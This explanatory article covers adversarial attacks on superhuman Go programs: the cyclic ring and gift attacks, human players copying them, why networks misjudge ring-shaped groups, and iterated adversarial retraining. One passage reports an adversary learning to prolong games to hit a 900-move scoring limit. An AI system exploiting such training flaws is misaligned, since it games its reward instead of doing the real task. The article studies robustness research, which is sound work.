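Search therefore improves KataGo's decisions once the ring is on the board. But these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits, and the finished adversary sets longer traps. The researchers took five positions from its wins against KataGo at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came only from games KataGo had lost, it would presumably do better across all games with a billion visits. But that is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments, so more search alone is not a practical fix.

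Search needs a lot of computation to find these traps because it has to follow the right sequence nearly to the capture before the network's estimate changes. Until then, KataGo appears to be winning whatever it plays, so nothing directs the search towards the move that saves the ring. A player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* ran KataGo on a position from one of the games and found that every legal move got at least 50 of the first 10,000 visits. Each extra move in the trap also multiplies the number of sequences the search might have to check.

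The adversary gains much less from searching. Against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and searching more than that did not help and may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy does not rely on looking further ahead. Its inaccurate predictions may also limit the benefit of search, because a longer search relies on more predicted replies.

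### Amateurs against the adversary

Tony Wang, the novice who beat both adversaries, won by much smaller margins against the cyclic one. The researchers report that other novices also beat it during its month on the public Go server KGS, but that its attack worked against other programs there.

A human can beat the adversary just by noticing the threat and responding, for example by connecting the ring to another group. By then the adversary has usually given up so much of the board that it cannot recover.

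The adversary also struggles against checkpoint 39, a very early version of KataGo and the first opponent in its curriculum. It did well against this checkpoint at first, but its win rate fell as it learned to beat stronger versions. After studying games from the middle of training, Pelrine suggested that checkpoint 39 plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and that some of them happen to save the group even though the checkpoint is no better at spotting the traps. Human beginners often play such moves too because they can't tell when a defence is needed.

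## Can people use the attack by hand, and is KataGo still superhuman?

A person can't run A-MCTS in their head or query KataGo's network during a game. To use the cyclic attack by hand, a player has to understand it as a plan and carry it out without knowing exactly how the program will reply. The adversary has a similar problem against programs other than KataGo, because it often mispredicts their replies.

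### Does the attack work on other programs?

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic-adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. Tony Wang gave the results in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong essay. With both programs set to superhuman strength, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97% against KataGo. It won these games by capturing rings of stones, as it does against KataGo.

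During these games, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Adapting it to the other programs would have taken a lot of engineering, and the team was not sure it would help. In the same discussion, Wu also suggests that some programs' styles may happen to favour moves that make rings harder to set up. He thinks it matters more that the adversary had trained only against KataGo, and he expects that one trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat that program consistently.

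Wu also set up positions containing large rings and tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, on them. All three badly misjudged the positions, as KataGo does. The weakness is therefore more widespread than it appears from the win rates, and the adversary's main difficulty may be getting an unfamiliar program into such a position.

The evidence is weaker for two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy. Tony Wang cites a video in which both misjudge positions with rings, but he points out that an attacker would have to reach such a position in a real game. Another commenter says that Chinese and Japanese players tried the attack on FineArt and that it worked, but gives no game records.

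### How a strong amateur copied it

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then used it without a computer's help during play. According to the LessWrong essay, he is about a 6 dan amateur, which it compares to an international master in chess. *Human games* records his results.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
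| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program on KGS | Not stated | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005, with a nine-stone head start | Not stated | Won one published game |
| KataGo, with a newer network | 100,000 | Won one published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won one published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest program that people could play on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it (93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to nearly 100%), so he was clearly the favourite. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Nine games against Leela Zero are too few to show that he would usually beat it. The single games at 100,000 visits show that the attack can succeed at that setting, but not how often.

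The KataGo network in the table was one Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had attacked. Pelrine could therefore use the method on a network the adversary had not trained against.

The most surprising game is the one Pelrine won after giving the program nine extra stones. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones. According to *Human games*, a top human player with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. A lead of that size is little protection against the attack because the program can lose it all in one large capture.

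People can carry out the attack by hand because it doesn't depend on exact replies. The essay's instructions follow the same stages as the adversary's games. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending, so the attacker can ignore many of its moves. But the essay's author thinks most people would fail, because the method requires sound basic Go skills.

Tony Wang mentions another player, a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili, who appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand after giving them a nine-stone head start. Pelrine later learned a different attack and used it to beat a retrained KataGo in a game shown in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

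### Ke Jie's advice to play badly

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost all three games of a 2017 match against AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. In August 2026, he told livestream viewers that people had found the weakness of the best programs and could now beat them by pretending to be stupid. The Chinese business-news outlet 三言财经 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and humans then found they could do the same. In his account, the player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and the program gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this in 2017.

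His description fits the cyclic attack and Pelrine's nine-stone game, but he was describing what others had done and gave no results of his own. It also makes the attack sound easier than it is. Random moves along the edge mostly lost to KataGo, even when KataGo did not search, so the moves that look stupid also have to build the trap.

Nobody outside DeepMind can check the claim about AlphaGo, because the company never released the program. The claim is plausible, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo use closely related methods and share the weakness. The claim about the best current programs is more doubtful for KataGo, because its developers have since trained it on positions with rings.

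### The match against Shin Jin-seo

A month before Ke's remarks, the top-ranked player in the world had beaten KataGo in a very different way, with a two-stone handicap. Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean professional, won two of three games against it in Seoul in July 2026. In every game, he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo's bonus for playing White was only half a point.

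| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News*, describes the conditions. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not compute while Shin was thinking. A player could resign only when more than 30 points behind or after losing a large group.

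These limits reduced KataGo's search, but it was still large. Ten million visits can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so a similar machine could make roughly 50,000 in 20 seconds. That is hundreds of times the number KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level, though the match computer may have been faster or slower.

None of the reported rules banned the cyclic attack. In August, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*. Morse said that Shin could have tried the attack but that doing so would have been "lame". Morse also said that the attack would no longer work in its familiar form and that it played no part in Shin's wins.

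Shin did prepare with AI. According to the Guangzhou newspaper, he spent more than ten hours a day with Go programs, had never won a practice game with only two extra stones, and needed three to have a chance. KataGo is free to download, and Morse said that Shin had memorised its answers to one long opening sequence. This is much less systematic than training an adversary against a frozen copy. KataGo's second move in Game 1 was so unusual that Shin said his preparation had come to nothing and he had wanted to start again.

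Morse thinks this move upset Shin's judgement for the rest of the game. Shin played too cautiously at first and then felt forced to attack. Because of a small mistake at move 90, he had to capture a group of KataGo's stones in the centre. He failed, and later lost a large group of his own.

For Game 2, Shin chose the opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long sequence of moves that fills much of one corner. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), 羊城晚报's report on the game, explains that this left KataGo less of the board to catch up in. Tony Wang had named the same opening as an old weakness of Go programs that their developers had since fixed. Shin did not need KataGo to make a mistake in the opening, because a roughly equal result in the corner preserved his lead. He later survived a difficult fight, during which he thought at one point that he was losing.

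Game 3 was calmer. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that Shin avoided major fights, began an attack at move 80 that gave him a large area at the top and in the centre, and then protected his lead until the end.

### What the handicap says about KataGo's strength

Morse estimates that Shin's head start was worth about 18.5 points, which means Shin lost about 14 points of it in Game 2 and 7 in Game 3. If the games had started even, losing that many points would have meant losing both. The comparison is rough because he would have played differently without the handicap. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up some points to keep the position simple, which made sense only because he was ahead.

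His result was still much better than people had expected. FineArt regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them, or slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would be

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or about 3%. He probably had a better chance than that under the match conditions. Professionals playing FineArt online get about a minute per move, while Shin had hours to think.

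KataGo's settings may also have helped him. It has a mode for handicap games that makes it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent. KataGo learned this mode from games in which one side searches more than the other. Morse believes the organisers had turned it down. He says they plan to strengthen KataGo's settings next year, and may also let it think during its opponent's turns.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that two stones and the limits on KataGo made it roughly even with the best human. Without any handicap, KataGo would very probably still have been stronger.

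Some headlines left out the handicap. PC Gamer's was *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* called Shin the first human to break through the KataGo wall in its headline, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), but the article's summary mentions the two stones and limits the claim to official games. Guancha's headline mentions the two stones at the start.

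Pelrine beat KataGo repeatedly, without a handicap, more than three years before Shin did. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* covered his 14 wins in 15 games. Shin's wins were the first in official games against KataGo, and he won them without using a known flaw. The last human to beat a top program in an official game on equal terms was Lee Sedol, who won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016.

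### The dispute over "superhuman"

The LessWrong essay argues from Pelrine's wins that no Go program deserved to be called superhuman, because a strong human can beat even the best ones. The author originally wrote that Go was no longer "solved", but changed the wording after readers objected that a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known.

One critic replied that the humans were carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using a lot of computation. The author answered that a chess player who used a computer to prepare against Magnus Carlsen, and then beat him with what it found, would still have won the game. The player could not memorise a reply to every possible move, so they would have to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions. The author argued that this is what knowing a game normally means. The critic thought the player's credit for the win would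 be doubtful if they had been able to test millions of moves on a simulation of Carlsen.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games with one trick, which worked so reliably only because the program was frozen. Where he learned the trick does not change the results of those games.

The author also doubts that a much weaker player could exploit any weakness in Carlsen's play. An adversary would find flaws, but exploiting them would probably take another top grandmaster. Nobody can test this properly, because nobody can freeze a human player and play him a million times. If the author is right, losing to a novice-level opponent is a more unusual failure than having weaknesses, which every player has.

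Wang and colleagues beat KataGo and still call it superhuman in the same paper, because they distinguish its average performance from its worst-case performance.

Morse estimates that KataGo is within about 14 points, and perhaps within 7 or 8, of a perfect player who does not know where KataGo will go wrong. Pelrine did know, and he overcame a nine-stone handicap, which is worth roughly 100 points on Morse's scale. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Morse was guessing about the KataGo of 2026 and Pelrine beat an earlier version. But they illustrate how a program can be close to perfect in normal games and still lose badly to a much weaker player.

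Another objection was that the essay's title referred to all Go programs, although the evidence concerned only KataGo. Tony Wang replied by citing the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245, within the world's top 250. Both programs are stronger than any human, so an ordinary player with that record against them should be at least as good. But the adversary loses to Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur. He concluded that both programs have a flaw, and the commenter who raised the objection withdrew it.

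His argument is convincing because of who won and how, rather than because of the 3.5% win rate. Any strong player might win that often against a slightly stronger one, so the rate alone would not show a flaw. It also doesn't measure how exploitable the programs are, because only a win rate above 50% gives a useful lower bound. Pelrine's six wins in nine games are better evidence that a person can use the weakness against Leela Zero, although he played too few games to show how often it works.

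The essay therefore shows that in early 2023 a strong amateur who knew the trick could regularly beat a leading KataGo-based program, but not that humans were anywhere near KataGo's level in normal play. The match with Shin suggests that they still are not. For the essay's claim to hold for today's KataGo, a human would have to beat it without a handicap. Morse is confident that KataGo has many other weaknesses, but he doubts that they are all as easy for people to understand as the ring.

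## Why does the program misjudge ring-shaped groups?

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge ring-shaped groups, so the cause is probably something they share. All four learned by self-play and use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. Wu's explanation involves both the self-play and the convolutional networks.

### Counting liberties around a ring

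Wu gave his explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, under the name polytope. Each layer of a convolutional network combines the information at every point on the board with that of the eight points around it. Information therefore moves only one point per layer and needs many layers to cross the board. KataGo also pools some information from the whole board at once, but a pooled total would not show which liberties belong to which group.

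To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs at least a rough count of its liberties. According to Wu, KataGo's inputs mark the stones that have exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network has to compute larger numbers itself. He suggests that it passes running totals along the connected stones. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and touches one more liberty, it passes four to the west. Other totals travel the opposite way. Adding the totals from each side to the stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole group.

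This works for any group that has ends, however many branches it has. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep going round.

Suppose 20 black stones form a ring along the edge of a 5-by-7 rectangle. A living white group fills the inside, and its two eyes do not touch the ring. White also surrounds the ring from outside, except for five empty points that each touch a different black stone, so the ring has five liberties. The table compares this ring with one in which a white stone replaces one of the black ones. It shows the count at the black stone halfway round from the replaced one, assuming no liberty touches either of them.

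| Layers | Count with one stone replaced | Count in the complete ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 |

After ten layers, the totals from the two sides have covered the whole ring, and every ten layers after that count it again. The ring ends up looking as safe as a group with 20 liberties, although White needs only five moves to fill the ones it has. A real network would not count this exactly, because it learns each layer separately and does not need exact numbers.

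To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which code follows connections without recording where it has been, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops. Keeping the record would use more of the network's capacity and rarely make a difference. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

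Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens, or at least that convolution and a lack of examples are the main reasons.

### What happens when the ring is cut

The LessWrong essay questioned whether miscounting fully explained the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties are inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his explanation. He had also edited positions from the adversary's games so that the ring no longer joined up but the inner group was still surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. It did not matter whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

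Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes. In a position they built by hand, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones opens or closes the ring. The swap does not affect the score, the best moves, any group's liberties or which groups are alive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

The closed ring therefore triggers the error, but this does not prove that the network miscounts liberties. It might instead have learned that large rings are safe, since in ordinary games they nearly always are. A counting error alone also does not explain some details well. KataGo sometimes misjudges a ring that is still missing one stone, even though a running total of its liberties should be correct. KataGo's inputs also include the exact count once a ring is down to three liberties, yet its estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

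### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the judgement goes wrong. Each layer of the network they attacked produces 256 channels, which are maps of the board with one number for each point. They compared nine versions of this network, all run without search. The last two versions had trained on ring positions.

On a ring position from a real game, the nine versions differed little in the early layers. From about layer 21, the two retrained versions clearly diverged from the others. At layer 26, the attacked version and the latest retrained one differed across the whole board in two or three channels.

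The same channels stood out when the researchers ran only the attacked version and compared a ring with a broken ring. The difference was weaker in a position where the ring was safe anyway. As a control, they changed a stone that didn't affect an already broken ring, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

These channels therefore respond to rings, not just to any small change. But the versions start to diverge several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may not be the root cause. The channels might only reflect a consequence of the error, such as a changed estimate of who is winning, which would also explain why they change across the whole board. A stronger test would be to alter them while the network evaluates a ring and see whether its judgement improves.

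Another approach is to look for the liberty count itself inside the network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an early study of Leela Zero's network, suggests using such methods to understand how the ring attack confuses a program about liberties. A commenter there recommends starting with eyes, because a network only needs to count up to two of them. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study tracing the error through the network's calculation, so Wu's counting rule remains a plausible guess about the mechanism.

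### A Go program without convolution

The role of convolution is easier to test. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the board into patches, here two points by two. In every layer, each patch can take information directly from any other patch, so information can cross a ring in a single layer. Wu had said he had no idea whether this would help.

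The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, its output layers and most of its training method, but replaced the main body of the network. The program learned only from games played by transformers. Training began with a 4-layer network, moved to 8 layers and then 16, and took 563 GPU-days in total.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computing, but it was very strong with enough search. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The transformer played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose to ninth place on the server. It also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the program, describes these games move by move.

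The original cyclic-adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its result against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against a frozen copy of the transformer for 409 GPU-days. The new adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. In one of these games, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, but the adversary built another group in the same space and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits.

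As a control, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it ended up about as strong as the 8-layer transformer. The new adversary easily beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but their experiment shows only that a program can have the weakness without it. Convolution may still make the problem worse. In their tests, the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers are slightly more robust. The result also does not refute Wu's counting rule. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it does not have to, and it could still learn a method that counts the same liberties twice.

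The transformer was also vulnerable on small boards, where rings are shorter. This is evidence against the objection that its 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring that covers much of the board. Its adversary won on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. KataGo's convolutional network had been vulnerable on boards down to 12 by 12, so the transformer had no obvious advantage. Tseng and colleagues think that a few more layers would not help, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different design might.

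### Mixing the two designs

A design that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks has given better results, though in an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which transformer blocks replaced three of the ten. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players.

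The researchers took positions from 24 of the cyclic-adversary's games against KataGo, with the ring already on the board, and had the adversary play each position 30 times against each network. It won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

Each network also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that predicted 0 everywhere, favoring neither player, would score about 1. The mixed network is therefore much less likely to be confidently wrong about rings, but on average it does no better than predicting 0 everywhere.

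The 24% figure is probably too optimistic as well, because nobody trained an adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues trained one against it. Still, the two networks learned from the same games, so the difference between them suggests that a network's design affects how badly it misjudges rings.

### Why self-play leaves the error in place

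With convolution ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely explanation, though they also mention deep learning in general. They think a program that plays only itself can settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture. In self-play, the same network chooses moves for both sides and rates the ring as safe whichever side it is playing, so Black does not defend it and White does not attack it. The ring survives, Black probably wins, and the network trains on another game in which a ring turned out to be safe. To correct the error, one side would have to spend many moves on an attack that the network rates as pointless.

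Rarity does not fully explain the error. KataGo had trained on more than 50 million games, and if even 0.1% of those contained rings, that would be 50,000 games. The true number is probably far lower, since Wu saw KataGo's judgement of rings change dramatically within two months after he added them to a few tenths of a percent of its training games. But however many rings appeared, the network could learn little from them if neither side attacked them.

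Starting some training games from the middle adds variety. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Trudeau and Bowling that always starting from the opening position can leave a program poorly trained on important later positions. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts games from positions that the program has reached or considered before. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that Go-Exploit learned faster and played better than AlphaZero's method at Connect Four and on small Go boards.

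KataGo already did something similar, starting some games after several moves chosen by its policy and others from slightly altered positions from earlier games. This did not remove the weakness, perhaps because the starting positions still came from the program's own style of play, which may rarely produce a ring-shaped group at risk of capture.

The transformer's one loss to a professional shows how a gap in the training games can become a weakness. Ryan Li beat it after it misplayed the Flying Dagger opening, but Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the transformer won. KataGo handles the opening better because its developers start about 14% of its training games from positions that self-play rarely reaches, including positions from this opening. Tseng and colleagues did not have that collection of positions, and the old weakness reappeared in the transformer, even though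 it is a completely different kind of network.

The ring weakness may not require self-play, however. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested had learned only from human games, and it lost most of its games from ring positions. The network was small and may have lost partly because it was weak in general. But the result fits the idea that a network misjudges endangered rings when it has seen too few of them, whether in human games or self-play. If so, self-play matters mainly because it gives the program no reason to produce more of these rings.

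### Why search does not correct it

KataGo's search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to score the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe, KataGo's defending moves and the opponent's attacking moves both look wasted, so the search spends little time on them.

A rough calculation shows how expensive this can be. Suppose a trap takes eight moves, four by each side, and on each of its turns KataGo has 20 moves that look equally good but do not help. This gives

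$$20^4 = 160{,}000$$

ways to play on, and the search has to find the capture at the end of each before it stops trusting them all. Suppose also that the search gives the attacker's correct move only a tenth of its visits each time. Then only one visit in 10,000 follows the attack to its end, and the total comes to 1.6 billion visits. A real search needs fewer, because it concentrates on the attack after finding a few captures.

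Even short traps are hard for KataGo to find. Wang and colleagues examined six positions that it had misplayed at 1,600 visits, in which the capture came only three moves after the last chance to escape. KataGo ranked a winning move first in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000, and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits and succeeded with 2.5 million.

This also helps explain why training does not remove the error. The network improves by imitating its own searches, and a full search uses between 600 and 2,000 visits in the KataGo training settings that Tseng and colleagues followed. A search of that size would have missed all six of the three-move traps, so the network could not have learned about them by imitating it.

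## How far did retraining fix the weakness?

Self-play almost never produces an endangered ring, so the simplest remedy is to start KataGo's training games from positions that contain one. Wu began doing this in December 2022.

### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers at first started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions modelled on the cyclic-adversary's games, a method Tseng and colleagues call positional adversarial training. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged and the developers added them. Because the attack is already under way when these games start, KataGo's search is more likely to find the capture, and the network can learn from the result that the ring was in danger.

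The training had little effect for several hundred million steps, but it then worked well against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page of games from the attackers' project, reports that the KataGo network of May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original cyclic-adversary. The undefended network had lost all 1,000 of its games without search.

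The attackers then fine-tuned the adversary, continuing its training against a frozen copy of the May 2023 network. After another 168 million steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 33%.

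These win rates are too low to give a useful bound on exploitability. But as with Leela Zero, even a low win rate suggests a flaw when the adversary was developed from one that loses to novices.

### The gift attack

By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much ring training as the May network. To find out whether it had weaknesses other than rings, Tseng and colleagues trained an early copy of the cyclic-adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, against the December network for about 1,700 GPU-days. The new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the number needed for superhuman play. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

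This "gift attack" depends on a rule against repetition. Without such a rule, two players could go on capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. The games here use positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The attack works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to one of the adversary's dead groups. It adds a second stone beside the first, although the adversary can capture both.
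2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return. But this would restore the board from before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next move to secure an eye. If the group already had one eye, it now has two and is alive.

KataGo can escape if it has a strong threat elsewhere. Once the adversary answers the threat, the board is different and KataGo may recapture.

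*Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these attacks, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first gives away two stones at move 206, which does no harm because the adversary's group still cannot make two eyes. It does the same at move 344, which lets a group at the top of the board live, and again at move 366, which saves a group on the left. KataGo loses by 10.5 points.

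The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain nothing even if KataGo could recapture. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from similar shapes that come up fairly often in normal games, where the order of moves is different and the rule does not matter.

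Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, so the ring training probably did not cause the problem. But the gift-adversary is highly specialised. It won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits.

Extra search prevents the gift much more easily than it prevents the capture of a ring, because the damage follows within two or three moves. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine learned the attack and beat KataGo when it used no search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could build the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the gift. Tseng and colleagues think the gift has to look slightly better to KataGo than any other move, without KataGo searching it enough to see what follows. A person can't control that balance very precisely.

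The adversary also exploited a flaw in its own training. Games ended at a limit of 900 moves, and the program scored the unfinished board. The adversary learned to prolong games with long ko fights, and at one point 59% of them hit the limit. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss.

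### New ring attacks in 2023 and 2024

Tseng and colleagues also kept training the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network. Over another 1,098 GPU-days, it played a series of KataGo networks released between August and December. They call it the continuous-adversary because they kept updating its opponent. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

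This adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original used a wider variety. The researchers suspect that KataGo's retraining had left fewer shapes that worked. Pelrine found the attack hard to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also threatened some valuable stones attached to it. He captured them, and KataGo then missed its final chance to save the rest.

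In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from a 91% win rate, and the continuous-adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. KataGo learned to beat the continuous-adversary faster than it had the original adversary.

The researchers then trained another adversary, this time against the May 2024 network. They named it the big-adversary because it builds a larger, elongated ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Fine-tuning it took only 293 GPU-days, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped. Pelrine tried the same approach against the December network and won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

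At 4,096 visits, the three fine-tuned ring adversaries won 47%, 65% and 75% of games against successively later networks. The adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, so these results don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. But although the May 2024 network had received almost five times as much ring training as the May 2023 one, there was still no sign that attackers were running out of rings that worked.

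### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add an attack to the training only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training a victim and training an adversary. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic-adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it could beat the latest adversary, froze the victim, and then trained the adversary to beat it.

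The victim learned from complete games against the adversary, so nobody had to choose positions by hand. These games made up 18% of the total, compared with well under 1% for KataGo's ring positions. The other 82% were self-play, to preserve the victim's general strength. A self-play game provides about twice as much training data, because the victim learns from both sides' moves, so self-play supplied

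$$\frac{0.82 \times 2}{0.82 \times 2 + 0.18} \approx 0.90$$

or 90% of the data. In earlier experiments, victims with 80% or less often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and those with 95% or more were slower to learn the defence.

Every victim learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely 100%. The victims remained vulnerable with only 4 visits. With at least 16, they usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Their training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped them resist the old attacks.

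The final victim lost some strength in normal play but was still far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it had started from and lost 66% of their games.

The ninth adversary, trained against this final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the others, it captured rings. The adversaries differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. The second built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth claimed an area first and let the victim enter it, so that the ring formed during the invasion. The seventh and eighth put ko fights inside the ring, and the ninth used a small diamond shape. A human defender can deal with all of them in much the same way, according to Tseng and colleagues, but the victims had to learn many of them separately.

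Three of the nine adversaries, in rounds five, six and eight, did badly against their victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary beat all of those victims, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier results don't show that they were safer. The weaker adversaries had probably become stuck on methods that worked only a little, and two of them had trained for a relatively short time. A developer who stopped after round five or six could easily have concluded that the defence had worked.

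The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. It could exploit both this network, which had learned from hand-picked positions, and the final victim, which had learned from complete games.

### Two attackers from outside the series

A real-world attacker would not have copies of the victim from every stage of its defence. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim. One started from the same early copy as the gift-adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this experiment, reports a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits.

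The researchers call it the atari-adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It lures the victim into forming a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one joint. The victim connects, which fills its own last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

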